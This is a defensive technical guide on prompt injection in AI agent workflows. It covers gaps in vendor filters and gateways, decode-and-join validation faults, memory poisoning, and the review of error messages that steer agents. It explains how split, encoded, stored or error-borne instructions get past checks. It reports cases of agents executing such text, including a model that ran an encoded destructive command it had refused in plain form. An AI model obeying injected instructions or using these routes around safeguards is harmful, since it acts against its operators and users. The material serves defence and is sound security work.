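# Hardening AI workflows against prompt injection when filters, gateways and policy checks are already in place

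## What do prompt filters, gateways and policy checks inspect?

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not give. The operator is the organisation that builds or runs an AI workflow and sets its tools, permissions and checks. The workflow may be a chat assistant or an agent, a program in which a model picks and runs tools such as a mailbox search or a payment form. Operators commonly use three kinds of check against injection. A prompt filter labels text as acceptable or suspicious. A gateway sits between applications, models and tools and can block traffic between them. A policy check allows or refuses an action that the model proposes. Each covers only part of what reaches a model, and some vendors document in detail what their products leave out.

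### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes a single input, a sequence of tokens (fragments of text, about four characters each in English). Before each call, the application assembles this sequence from the operator's standing instructions (called the system prompt), the earlier conversation, the user's latest message, any documents a search has found, and the output of tools that have already run. The model computes the next token from the whole sequence, appends it and repeats the process. Markers show where the system prompt ends and the user's turn begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight. This weighting is a learned tendency, so it lacks the guarantee of a parameterised database query, which treats a supplied value as a value whatever characters it contains.

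AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives an example involving a banking assistant. (Bedrock is Amazon's service for running models, and Guardrails is its filter.) The developer's instruction describes the model as a polite banking assistant, while the attacker's message describes it as a chemistry expert and asks a chemistry question. Both messages assign the model a role, so a filter can't tell from the words alone which one the developer wrote.

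Microsoft divides prompt injection into two classes. In direct injection, the end user types the malicious text. In indirect injection, somebody plants it in outside content, such as a document or an e-mail, which the model later processes, often for a user who doesn't know it is there. Unlike a direct attacker, an indirect attacker doesn't need access to the assistant, only a way to get an e-mail or a web page into its input.

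An operator can try to mark untrusted text within the model's input. Azure's spotlighting option converts documents to Base64 (a way of writing data as plain letters and digits) and configures the model to treat them as less trustworthy than user and system prompts. It was off by default as of July 2025. Even when it is on, it works only if the model treats the marked text as less trustworthy, which is one reason operators add checks outside the model.

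### Prompt filters

A prompt filter is a classifier or set of patterns that flags suspicious text, and sometimes suspicious files or images. It returns a label, a confidence level or a score. It usually runs before the model reads a prompt, and many products run it again on the reply.

Model Armor, Google's filter service, is a typical case. The operator sets the confidence level at which the filter reports a match (high, medium and above, or low and above) and chooses what happens after a match. In "inspect only" mode, the service writes a log entry and lets the traffic continue. In "inspect and block" mode, it returns a verdict, and the calling service is responsible for the actual blocking, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. Applications that call Model Armor directly through its API get detection only, according to Google Cloud's guide to integrations, so the prompt goes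 through if the application ignores the result.

The filter often receives much less text than the model does. Model Armor treats each prompt and each reply separately and keeps no memory of the conversation. Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* advises developers to submit only the user's latest message, without the history or the system prompt. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, which documents a plugin connecting Kong's gateway to the same filter, recommends the same narrow scope for accuracy. Leaving out the system prompt makes sense because it looks so much like an attack, but with this narrow scope the filter never scores the assembled text that the model reads.

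Developers using Bedrock Guardrails wrap the user's text in a special tag when their application calls a model through the InvokeModel interfaces. The prompt-attack filter evaluates only the tagged text, so if the developer forgets the tags, it evaluates nothing. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* gives the example of a prompt containing a system prompt, search results from trusted documentation and a user's question, and suggests that only the question may need evaluation. That is reasonable if the documentation is trustworthy, but if an outsider can edit one of those pages, an indirect injection reaches the model unfiltered.

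Azure's equivalent takes documents as a separate input from the prompt and analyses both before the model generates anything (Microsoft, *Prompt Shields*). It accepts a prompt of up to 10,000 characters and up to five documents (Microsoft, *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*).

### Gateways

A gateway is a proxy between applications, models and tools. It receives whole requests and responses, which it can log, screen, route, alter or block. It does not need its own filter. For example, the Bifrost gateway lets operators keep their Model Armor settings in Google Cloud and enforce Model Armor's verdicts at the gateway.

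Google's Agent Gateway intercepts each prompt a user sends to an agent and passes the content to Model Armor. If Model Armor flags the prompt, the user gets an error; otherwise, the prompt goes on to the agent. The gateway handles the agent's answer the same way before it reaches the user. It also intercepts the agent's requests to outside systems, and those systems' responses before the agent receives them.

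A gateway is well placed to screen traffic, but its effect depends on which message types it forwards for screening. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to outside software. According to Google Cloud, its Model Armor service screens tool calls, tool results, stored prompts and tool execution errors in MCP traffic, and attackers who write malicious tools target those errors. Model Armor lets through unscreened resources (files and records that a server offers), notifications, protocol errors and the list of available tools. The omission of the tool list matters because the list contains the descriptions a model uses to choose a tool. Google Cloud says the same message types are screened and unscreened on Google's own MCP servers.

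The unscreened list also includes "Streamable HTTP/SSE for MCP". Streamable HTTP is MCP's standard transport for remote servers, and Google Cloud does not say whether the exclusion covers the whole transport or only responses that arrive in pieces. An operator who relies on this screening should send a harmless test string through a live connection and look for it in the log.

Of the traffic between users and agents, the gateway sends Model Armor only streamed queries addressed to agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). Model Armor never receives content from other frameworks, such as LangChain.

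Cloudflare works at the edge of the operator's network. As of October 2025, Cloudflare's *Firewall for AI (beta)* described detection on incoming requests in JSON, a common format for structured data. Documents that an application fetches from its own database after the request arrives do not pass through that edge.

### Policy checks

A policy check is a rule applied outside the model to an action the model has proposed, such as a tool call, before any program carries it out. The check inspects the tool's name and arguments, and preferably also the identity of the user the agent is working for. It then allows the action, refuses it, or holds it until a person approves it.

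Take an assistant that enters invoices for an accounts department.

1. A clerk asks the assistant to process the day's invoices. A prompt filter can score the request before the model reads it.
2. The model proposes a mailbox search. A policy check can compare the search with the clerk's permissions before it runs.
3. The search returns six e-mails. A filter can score them before they enter the model's input, which is where an indirect injection would arrive.
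4. The model proposes a payment. A policy check can compare the account number with the supplier register.
5. The model writes a summary for the clerk. A filter can score it before it appears on the screen.

If checks run only at the first and last steps, the e-mails and the payment go through unexamined. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents* lists nearly the same places to secure against indirect injection (user input, tool input, tool output and the final answer). Its controls include user confirmation and custom verifiers as well as content filtering.

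### What four products document

Each entry carries the date of the documentation behind it. A product with no row for some kind of traffic may still screen it.

| Traffic | Product and route | Documented handling | Source and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User text | Model Armor | Each prompt separately; no decoding of Base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding or ciphertext | Google Cloud, Oct 26, 2026 |
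| User text | Model Armor through Agent Gateway | Streamed queries to ADK agents only | Google Cloud, Oct 26, 2026 |
| User text | Bedrock Guardrails, InvokeModel interfaces | Tagged text only; no prompt-attack filtering without tags | AWS, Jun 27, 2026 |
| User text | Azure Prompt Shields | Prompts, before generation | Microsoft, May 2026 |
| User text | Cloudflare | Incoming JSON requests only | Cloudflare, Oct 2025 (beta) |
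| Retrieved documents | Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise, Agent Runtime and Apigee | Grounding data (text fetched to support an answer) and web search results | Google Cloud, Sep 29, 2026 |
| Retrieved documents | Model Armor through Agent Gateway | No screening of uploaded files such as PDFs | Google Cloud, Oct 26, 2026 |
| Retrieved documents | Bedrock Guardrails, InvokeModel interfaces | Only where the developer tags them | AWS, Jul 2026 |
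| Retrieved documents | Azure Prompt Shields | Up to five documents | Microsoft, Dec 2025 |
| Tool arguments | Model Armor through Agent Gateway | MCP tool-call requests | Google Cloud, Oct 26, 2026 |
| Tool results | Model Armor through Agent Gateway | MCP tool-call responses and execution errors; not resources or protocol errors | Google Cloud, Oct 26, 2026 |
| Tool arguments and results | Model Armor for Google's own MCP servers | Same coverage as through Agent Gateway | Google Cloud, Aug 14, 2026 |
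| Model replies | Model Armor on Gemini models in Agent Platform | Non-streamed replies only | Google Cloud, Sep 29, 2026 |
| Model replies | Bedrock Guardrails | Guardrail can block replies; the interface example for prompt attacks sets input options only | AWS, Jun 27, 2026 |
| Streamed replies | Model Armor through Agent Gateway | Streams from ADK agents; not streams from outside models in OpenAI's format | Google Cloud, Oct 26, 2026 |
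| Length limit | Model Armor injection filter | 65,536 tokens; none in real-time streaming mode; 4 MB for files | Google Cloud, Nov 23, 2026 |
| Length limit | Azure Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters for the prompt | Microsoft, Dec 2025 |

These entries go out of date quickly. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list a token limit of 2,000 in May 2025, 10,000 for the injection filter that July, and 65,536 from August 25, 2026. Agent Gateway screening became generally available only in June 2026.

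How a filter handles input over its size limit matters as much as the limit itself. If a text is too long for Model Armor's injection filter and the filter finds no match, it returns "execution skipped" rather than "no match found". The service also skips files over 4 MB. An application that blocks traffic only on a match will let skipped text through. The gateway software LiteLLM splits long prompts into chunks to stay within Azure's 10,000-character limit. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* describes sending the chunks one at a time and stopping at the first that triggers an intervention. Each chunk is checked separately, so an instruction split between two chunks may look harmless in both.

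When a reply is streamed, the user can see the first words before the model has produced the last, so the timing of inspection matters. Kong's plugin buffers part of the reply before inspecting it. The operator sets the buffer size, and smaller buffers cause less delay. Bifrost applies the filter to the collected reply, not to individual pieces of the stream.

Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* states that requests continue without screening when Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or is not available in the region. This keeps the application running but lets an occasional prompt through unscreened. The command that adds this integration to a project's baseline settings starts in inspect-only mode, so an operator who changes nothing else gets logging but no blocking.

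### Estimates and rules

A filter labels a message by estimating from its wording whether it is an injection. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection*, dated November 22, 2026, describes a score from 1 to 99 on which low numbers mean a likely injection. The score has no effect until the operator writes a rule, for example to block every request that scores below 20. A message that scores 25 passes that rule. A stricter cut-off of 50 stops it, but also blocks more legitimate messages. The rule applies its cut-off exactly, but its results depend on how accurate the score is.

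Every threshold trades missed attacks against false alarms. Google Cloud describes "low and above" as potentially suitable for injection, where a missed attack is seriously harmful, but the same page also advises starting at "high" or "medium and above" to limit false alarms. Both positions are defensible. An attacker who can try several wordings benefits from any setting that lets some of them through, and only measurement can show how often that happens.

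A rule can also check the action itself. For example, a rule that allows payments only to accounts in the supplier register gives the same result however persuasive an e-mail is, because it doesn't use the e-mail's wording as an input. AWS says prompts and guardrails reduce the likelihood of a successful injection, and it also asks developers to clean and normalise inputs in application code. That code is similarly predictable, but it doesn't decide whether a payment is allowed.

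Rules fail too, usually because they omit something. The supplier rule blocks payments to unregistered suppliers, but without a separate rule about amounts, it allows a registered supplier to be paid ten times the right amount. It also depends on how suppliers are registered. If an agent can add a supplier because an e-mail told it to, the rule will allow payments to the account given in that e-mail.

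## How can content pass every check and still become an instruction later?

A check's result applies only to the exact text that was checked. If a program or model changes the text afterwards, the new version is unchecked. The two changes that matter most are decoding and joining. In a decode step, a workflow or model turns encoded content (data in a form such as Base64, compression or encryption) into readable text or runnable code. In a join step, it combines separate pieces of text or data into one prompt, command or record. Even if a filter correctly accepts every piece, the joined text can contain a sentence that the same filter would have flagged.

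### A supplier's invoice

An accounts department might receive invoices by e-mail and use an agent to pay them. The workflow has a prompt filter, a schema check (which tests whether a record has the right fields and value types) and a policy check on payments.

Its security staff want to know which text reaches which component, so they email an invoice with a harmless marker phrase, "blue heron 4417", split between two places. They put "blue heron" in the subject line and "4417" in a note inside the attached PDF. They set each check to log any text containing the complete phrase.

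1. The e-mail arrives. The filter scores the subject and the body as plain text. Mail systems send attachments as Base64, so the filter receives the PDF as a long run of letters and digits. It finds half of the marker and logs nothing.
2. A program called the attachment reader decodes the PDF and extracts its text. "4417" is now readable, but no check runs here.
3. A model reads the PDF's text and fills in a JSON record with structured fields (named slots) for the invoice number, amount, account number and note. Ordinary code copies the e-mail's subject into another field. The schema check confirms that the amount is a number and the note is text, and passes the record.
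4. A database stores the record.
5. Two days later, a clerk asks the agent to prepare the day's payments. The filter scores the clerk's request, which contains no part of the marker.
6. A program called the prompt builder combines the operator's instructions, the clerk's request and the stored record. Its template prints the subject and the note side by side, so "blue heron 4417" appears in full for the first time. No check reads the finished prompt.
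7. The agent's model proposes a payment. The policy check compares the account number with the supplier register and allows it.
8. The model writes a summary that includes the phrase, and the clerk's browser displays it.

The log is empty and every check worked as designed, yet the complete phrase still reached a model that can propose payments. An instruction could reach the model the same way. The test shows only that the text arrives, not whether the model would obey it. If it did, the policy check would catch only a wrong account number, so the agent could still pay a registered supplier twice.

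### An old fault in ordinary software

Programmers made this mistake long before language models. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of recurring software and hardware faults. Its entry *CWE-179*, which dates from 2006, covers "early validation", in which a program validates its input before modifying it, so dangerous input can appear after the validation. Most reports of this fault concern file paths, but MITRE notes that the concept applies wherever validation occurs.

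MITRE's *CWE-180* covers a narrower case, in which a program validates data before converting it to standard form. The example is a Java program that accepts a file path only if it begins with the name of an approved folder, then resolves the path to its actual location. A path that begins with the approved name can also contain the notation for "go up one level", so it can pass the test and lead outside the folder. The corrected program resolves the path first and compares the result with the approved name. The invoice workflow has the same flaw, because the filter scores an attachment before another program decodes it.

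Cleaning content can also make it unsafe. MITRE's *CWE-182* describes filters that reduce data to an unsafe value. If a program deletes a forbidden sequence only once, the text on either side may join to form the same sequence again. An operator who strips formatting or invisible characters from e-mails should therefore score the stripped text, because that is what the model will read.

MITRE's *CWE-174* describes double decoding, in which a program decodes the same input twice and so weakens any check between the two steps. Suppose the accounts department improves its workflow by having the gateway decode attachments before the filter scores them. If the attachment reader then removes another layer of encoding, the model will read a different version from the one the filter scored.

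Experienced developers still make double-decoding errors. The GCVE vulnerability database lists a flaw, published in October 2026, in the web application framework Hono. Decoding a web address twice let outsiders reach files without an authentication check. The entry records no known exploitation.

For all four weaknesses, MITRE recommends decoding input and converting it to the application's internal form before validating it, and not decoding the same input twice. MITRE also expects errors caused by validating too early to become more common as secure programming spreads, because they usually come from badly built defences. An organisation that has just added several filters therefore has more places where it could validate input too early.

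### Where the comparison breaks down

In ordinary software, decoding happens in code that a reviewer can find. A language model can also decode text while it produces its answer. Given a Base64 string or a paragraph in another language, it may work out the meaning and act on it, even if no program in the workflow decoded or translated the text. A diagram of the workflow would show only the prompt and the answer, not the decoding.

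Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context* that an agent may understand languages or encodings that the detector in front of it doesn't. In one public case they review, Anthropic's model Claude refused a destructive command written plainly in a document but carried out an encoded version. They add that encoding doesn't always work, since a filter can reject text simply because it looks encoded.

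Models can also assemble an instruction from separate pieces of retrieved text. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in e-mail, GitHub and Slack settings. On average, agents combined the incomplete pieces and carried out the resulting instruction in 61.4% of attempts, against 32.8% for a comparable attack with the instruction in one piece. These adaptive attacks were revised over many runs against the agent under test, so an outsider who can send a company only one e-mail and never sees the result would probably succeed less often. Even so, a filter that scores each tool result separately is unlikely to recognise such an instruction, because no single result contains all of it.

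MITRE's remedy is also harder to apply to language. A program can resolve a file path to a single form, but a request to pay an invoice early has no standard form, because a writer can phrase it in countless ways and in any language the model knows. Prompts also have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that protect databases. For that reason, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

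Even a filter placed where it receives exactly the text the model will read can misclassify that text, because the correct classification depends on what the user wanted. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document containing a request to send a completed report to an address. The request is content to report if the user wanted a summary, but a legitimate command if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

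### Text that waits in storage

In the invoice workflow, the payment prompt comes two days after the e-mail. The database stores the note without a source label, a record of where data came from and how far it may be trusted. The prompt builder then reads the note from the company's own database, with nothing to show that a supplier wrote it.

Agents with long-term memory have the same problem. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes how an agent may save an outsider's text as a standing rule and follow it in a later session, when the page or e-mail it came from is no longer there. Deleting the malicious e-mail then doesn't help. A ban on stored rules would also block users' legitimate requests to remember things, so the agent needs to know who asked for each rule.

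*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured each stage of this route separately. The researchers built 486 test cases in online shopping, travel and finance for an agent with a memory, a file workspace and tools. The agent first received the attacker's text. The researchers then discarded the conversation, keeping only what the agent had stored, and opened a new session with an innocent request.

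| Stage | What the researchers counted | Average over five models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | Attempts in which the agent stored the text | 77.4% |
| Re-entry | Stored texts that reached the model in the later session | 86.3% |
| Activation | Returned texts that had the effect the attacker wanted | 64.6% |
| Whole route | Attempts that achieved the attacker's goal | 41.9% |

The overall attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) hides large differences between models. In the shopping setting, Llama-3.1-8B stored the injected text in 96.3% of attempts but acted on it in only 39.6% of the cases where it was retrieved. GLM-5.1 stored it in 37.0% of attempts, then acted on it every time it was retrieved. An operator using Llama-3.1-8B would gain most by limiting what stored text can make the agent do. An operator using GLM-5.1 would gain most by controlling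 what is retrieved from storage, since the model already refuses to store much of the injected text.

The kind of storage also mattered. Text in files that the agent loads at the start of every session always came back, while text that the agent had to search for came back about half the time. In 79.4% of the cases where stored text failed to return, the agent hadn't run the search. An operator can't count on the agent skipping the search, and in the invoice workflow there is no search to skip, because the prompt builder loads the record for every payment.

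Attempts to introduce false facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences. This is a problem for filters that look for commands. A note claiming that a supplier has agreed new payment terms contains no command, but it may affect a payment more than a command would.

Xie and colleagues also ran four open-source filters on the same attacks. Depending on the filter, they detected 0% to 14.8% of the attacks when the text first arrived and 0.4% to 36.2% when it returned in the later session. Three of the four did better on the returning text and one did worse. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later one covers only attacks that had survived storage. The results suggest that filtering stored text again is worthwhile, though even the best filter missed nearly two thirds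 of the returning attacks.

### How to map a workflow

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) treats prompt injection as a data-flow problem in which text from a database enters a prompt template without anyone making sure it is safe there. A reviewer who accepts this view needs to follow each piece of outside text through the workflow and write down every place where it changes form.

1. **List the outside sources.** Include anything that somebody outside the organisation can write, such as e-mails, attachments, web pages, form entries and error messages from other companies' services. Add internal sources that outsiders can influence. In Chang and colleagues' account, an e-mail from a colleague may count as trusted under the system's policy and still carry an injection, so the list should record who can write to a source as well as its official status.

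2. **Follow each source to every place it ends up.** Write down each decode, join, storage and retry step on the way. A retry step is a point where text returned after a failure goes back to the model, and such text often contains retry guidance, which tells the model what to do next. Work from the code and from a log of a real run, because design documents tend to leave out conversions that a library performs automatically. Microsoft gives similar advice on threat modelling for AI, and calls the process that assembles prompts "a first-class security boundary".

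3. **Name the component that performs each step.** "The system decodes the attachment" isn't enough, because somebody has to know which program to change. Enter every model call as a possible decode step and a possible join step, since a model may do either without leaving a trace in the code.

4. **Record the last check before each step and the first check after it.** Note what each check actually receives, for example "encoded attachment" or "account number only". A filter in a logging mode doesn't count as a check here, because it can't stop anything.

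5. **Send a marker through.** Use a harmless phrase, as the accounts department did, and compare the logs with the map. If the phrase turns up somewhere the map doesn't predict, a step is missing.

It also helps to work backwards from the places where text can do damage. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) attaches a yes/no question to each. The question is whether text arriving at a prompt builder or a memory is safe to place among trusted instructions, or whether a value going to a program that runs commands is safe to execute. Automated code analysis can find many of these routes by tracing data from where it enters a program to where it leaves, and MITRE rates the technique highly for finding filters that collapse data into unsafe values. The analysis can follow text as far as the model call, but it can't determine what the model will do with it.

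A final check for missing crossings can use *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which lists common ones in agent systems, including outside content entering a prompt, memory entering a session, an agent calling a tool and one agent writing to another. *Every Component Passed Review*, the slides from a 2026 talk at the TROOPERS security conference, recommends treating every such hand-off as a trust boundary. The title fits the invoice workflow, where separate reviews of the filter, the database and the payment agent would find nothing wrong with any of them.

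The map for the invoice workflow looks like this.

| Step | Kind | Component | Last check before | First check after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attachment becomes readable text | Decode | Attachment reader | Filter, on the encoded attachment | Schema check, on field types |
| PDF text enters the extraction prompt | Join | Extraction program | Filter, on the encoded attachment | Schema check, on field types |
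| PDF text becomes field values | Possible decode or join | Extraction model | Filter, on the encoded attachment | Schema check, on field types |
| Subject and PDF fields become one record | Join | Extraction program | Filter, on the subject and the encoded attachment | Schema check, on field types |
| Record enters the database | Storage | Database | Schema check, on field types | Policy check, on the account number |
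| Record, request and instructions become one prompt | Join | Prompt builder | Filter, on the clerk's request only | Policy check, on the account number |
| Prompt becomes a proposed payment | Possible decode or join | Payment agent's model | Filter, on the clerk's request only | Policy check, on the account number |
| Payment service's error text returns to the model | Retry | Agent program | None | Policy check, on the next proposed payment |
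| Summary becomes a web page | Decode | Clerk's browser | None | None |

The supplier's note is the clearest gap. Two models read it, and no check examines its wording once it becomes readable. Based on the table, another filter pass could go in two places: after the attachment reader, and just before the payment prompt goes to the model. The second would also catch text that becomes suspicious only when the subject and the note are combined. Vendors advise against sending the operator's instructions to a filter, so the prompt builder should submit only the combined supplier text. The procedures for decoding attachments and checking fields come later, as do the rules for retries.

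The last row is easy to overlook because the payment is already complete, but anything that displays a model's answer can also be a decode step. In another public case that Chang and colleagues review, a terminal program interpreted part of a model's reply as a control code and sent customer data out over the network, even though the model hadn't called any tools.

Existing permissions alone don't close these gaps. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) examined a healthcare application whose database and user interface already enforced access controls. Its designers had planned these controls for human users, and an agent that assembled prompts from several data sources created ways around them. In the accounts department, the supplier can't access the payment system, but the supplier's note ends up in the prompt of an agent that can.

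A map goes out of date when somebody edits a prompt template, connects a new tool or updates a library. For instance, an update that lets the attachment reader open ZIP archives adds a decode step without changing the department's own code.

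## How should error messages and retry guidance be reviewed?

A model may follow retry guidance in an error message, such as "log in again" or "wait before retrying", much as it would follow a user's request. In the supplier-payment workflow, such text reached the payment agent unchecked. A reviewer needs to find out who wrote each message, decide how much of it the model needs, and limit what the agent can do after a failure.

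### Who writes the text

Retry guidance may come from the operator, for example in a handler that turns a failed call into a message for the model, or from the tool's maker, in the tool's source code. It may also come from an outsider, because some tools pass on responses from other people's servers. If a web-fetch tool returns the text of a site's error page, the site's owner can write text that the model will read.

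An error message can combine text from several sources. A fetch tool might return "Could not load page", written by the tool's developer, followed by an explanation from the web server and "You may try again twice" from the operator's error handler. The model receives all of this as one run of text, with nothing to mark where each source's text begins and ends unless a program adds labels.

The operator can edit its own text and review a tool maker's fixed messages whenever it installs a new version. It can't review messages from outside servers in advance, because their owners can change a response at any time or send different text to different visitors.

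### Why agents act on it

Developers want agents to recover from failures on their own, and official guidance encourages tool makers to help them do so. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) notes that the MCP specification describes tool execution errors as feedback that lets a model correct itself and retry, and that Anthropic's guide for tool authors recommends specific, actionable error responses. Benchmarks also reward recovery. ToolMaze, the recovery benchmark from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), gives credit to an agent that repeats a call after a temporary fault or switches tools after a permanent one.

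The position of the text also matters. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes an agent, OpenDev, that gradually stopped following its opening instructions in long sessions. Short reminders placed just before the model's next turn worked better. This evidence comes from an engineer's experience, not a controlled test, but error messages also arrive just before the model chooses its next action, so the model may be more likely to follow them.

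An agent can't see for itself that a login has expired or that a service has reached its limit, so it depends on the error message for both the cause and the remedy. It can find some mistakes in its own call, such as sending "40 gallons" where a tool expects a number.

### What rewording an error changes

Xu and Wu first surveyed the error text in 150 widely used MCP servers. Of 3,001 messages, 949 included a next step, and 477 of those steps were right only under conditions the server can't observe, such as whether the caller has a terminal. For credential errors, 62 of 67 next steps were to run a terminal command, change a configuration or visit a web page. AI agents labelled the messages from source code, following a written codebook.

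The researchers then tested what agents do with such messages. They took tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use in which a program checks the final state of each service. They replayed a task up to a chosen call, made that call fail, saved the state and continued from it with different error texts. There were 24 scenarios for each of seven failure types. Every scenario had six texts:

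- a generic notice, "Operation failed."
- the cause alone
- the cause with a correct next step, in two wordings
- the cause with an incorrect step, in one version that the agent could carry out and another that it couldn't

Five OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna) ran each text three times, for 15,120 trials in all. They could use only the tools in the task and had no terminal, browser or clock.

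In the rate-limit scenarios, a service rejected a call because the agent had reached its limit. The models recovered in 6% of trials on average when the error message used GitHub's wording, "Wait before retrying." Mean recovery rose to 88% when the message named the call to repeat, as in "Wait a few seconds and call place_order again". The simulated service accepted repeated calls immediately, so the gain came from agents trying again instead of ending their turn. A live service that enforces its limit might reject an immediate retry.

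When credentials had expired, the models recovered in 82% of trials if the error message gave only the cause. Recovery fell to 45% when the message also included a terminal command they couldn't run, although each agent had a login tool that would have solved the problem. GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, fell most, from 75% to 6%, while GPT-5.5 fell from 76% to 58%. Xu and Wu link Astra's drop to OpenAI's description of it as a model that may take written boundaries too seriously. Five models from one company are too few to establish whether this is a general trend, but operators shouldn't assume that a newer model will ignore bad guidance.

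### What moving an error changes

The same words can also have different effects depending on where they appear in the conversation. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They sorted errors by the correct response: repeat the call after a temporary fault, change a value after a fixable one, or stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable one. They then varied where the error appeared, whether it came with a sentence of guidance, and whether the failed call stayed in the conversation.

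Five of the first six models tested retried a temporarily failed call in at most 37% of cases when the error was left in the tool's message. When the program restated the error as a note in the user's part of the conversation, the same five almost always acted correctly on temporary and fixable errors. But two models became worse at stopping when the note contained no guidance.

Deleting the failed call caused a more serious problem in Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after unrecoverable errors 95% of the time in the original conversation, but only 2% of the time when the researchers replaced the failed call with a guidance note. When they kept the failed call and added the same note as a new user turn, the model stopped every time.

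Woo and colleagues built that last arrangement into the software that runs the models. It raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks. The software inferred each error's kind from its wording and attached the right guidance to only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A version given the exact kind of each fault did 16.8 to 18.5 points better, which suggests that the program making the call should record why the call failed.

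Quoting a tool's error text in a new user turn creates a security problem, because models give user turns more authority than tool output. Woo and colleagues warn that a malicious error could exploit this, but they didn't test it. Operators who add such a turn should therefore put only their own guidance in it.

### From ordinary recovery to attacks

Both studies measured agents' recovery from ordinary failures, not their obedience to attackers. The results suggest that the wording and position of an error change what an agent does next, so anyone who controls them has some influence over the agent. The results don't show how often an attacker would succeed or how many attacks a rewritten error would stop.

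Recovery rates can hide whether agents follow bad suggestions in error messages. When credentials had expired, agents recovered 81% of the time if the message suggested a step naming the wrong tool, almost the same as when it gave only the cause. Yet Xu and Wu report that agents did carry out suggested steps that named tools they had. An agent can make an unwanted call because an error message suggested it, then finish the task correctly and be counted as a success.

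Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *CARI*. GPT-5.4-mini followed the same malicious instructions in 8.9% of trials when they were in a static file and in 93.3% when they were returned as an error. With a general warning in the system prompt that tool output may be unsafe, attacks still succeeded in 66.0% of trials with GPT-5.4-mini and 94.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A detailed policy listing forbidden operations cut these rates to 11.3% and 6.0%, but the agents then completed only 20.7% and 60.7% of comparable legitimate tasks. A prompt that forbids an operation outright also rules out its legitimate uses, so it makes more sense to control the error text before the model receives it.

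### How to review failure texts

1. Collect every failure text. Search the code for places where a tool, library, framework or check returns an error, then compare the list with real logs. In a test environment, provoke failures such as an unknown tool name, a wrong argument type, an expired login and a time-out. Record the exact text, its author and any next step it contains.

Reviewing only the responses flagged as errors can miss failures. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, triggered 21 failures on ten live MCP servers. Ten came back as results flagged as errors and eight as protocol errors, which Google's Model Armor does not screen in MCP traffic. The other three looked like successful results, although their text described a failure.

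2. Replace outside text with a fixed error code. The program that made the call should choose the code from a short list, such as LOGIN_EXPIRED, RATE_LIMITED or PAGE_UNAVAILABLE. An unfamiliar failure gets a general code that leads the agent to stop. The original text goes into a log for staff. If an AI assistant summarises those logs, the text will reach a model after all, so it needs a source label there.

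Other protocols already separate codes from prose. HTTP's Problem Details format includes a machine-readable error type for programs and a human-readable detail that they should not act on. HTTP also has a field for the retry delay. Mehan found no standard tool-failure code, retry delay or replay-safety field for completed failures in the MCP specification of July 28, 2026, so operators need their own list. They can also allow details that a program can verify, such as a delay between 1 and 300 seconds or a field name that appears in the tool's own definition.

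Woo and colleagues list several places where an operator can make the replacement. LangChain has components for tool errors and retries, and the OpenAI Agents SDK passes a tool's exception through a function that developers can configure. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore gateway can intercept responses. They found no controlled evaluation of the frameworks' error handlers, so operators have to test the one they choose.

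3. Attach guidance written by the operator. A code may be too terse for a small model. In 105 decisions, Mehan's test of Llama 3.2 (3.2 billion parameters) produced the preferred response 42 times with the original error and 39 times after he added a cause code. It produced the preferred response all 105 times when a sentence supplied the action. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters managed only 30 even with the sentence, so guidance doesn't remove the need for limits in code.

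OpenDev sorts errors into six types and keeps a guidance template for each in plain text outside the program, where a reviewer can read them all. Bui reports that specific guidance worked substantially better than a generic "try again". But OpenDev fills its templates with details such as the original error message. If that message came from an outsider, it would appear as the operator's advice, so a reviewer should remove the slot for the error message.

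4. Cap retries in the program. OpenDev allows three recovery prompts for one series of errors before it accepts the failure or lets the agent ask the user. The count should cover the whole task, because an agent that changes one word in a request could otherwise start again from zero. For a temporary fault in a read-only tool, ordinary code can wait and repeat the call without involving the model at all.

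Retrying an action with side effects needs more care. A payment that times out may still have gone through, so a second attempt may pay twice. Woo and colleagues advise restricting retry guidance to read-only calls, calls that are safe to repeat, and calls protected against duplicates. For anything else, the program should check the outcome of the original action before trying again.

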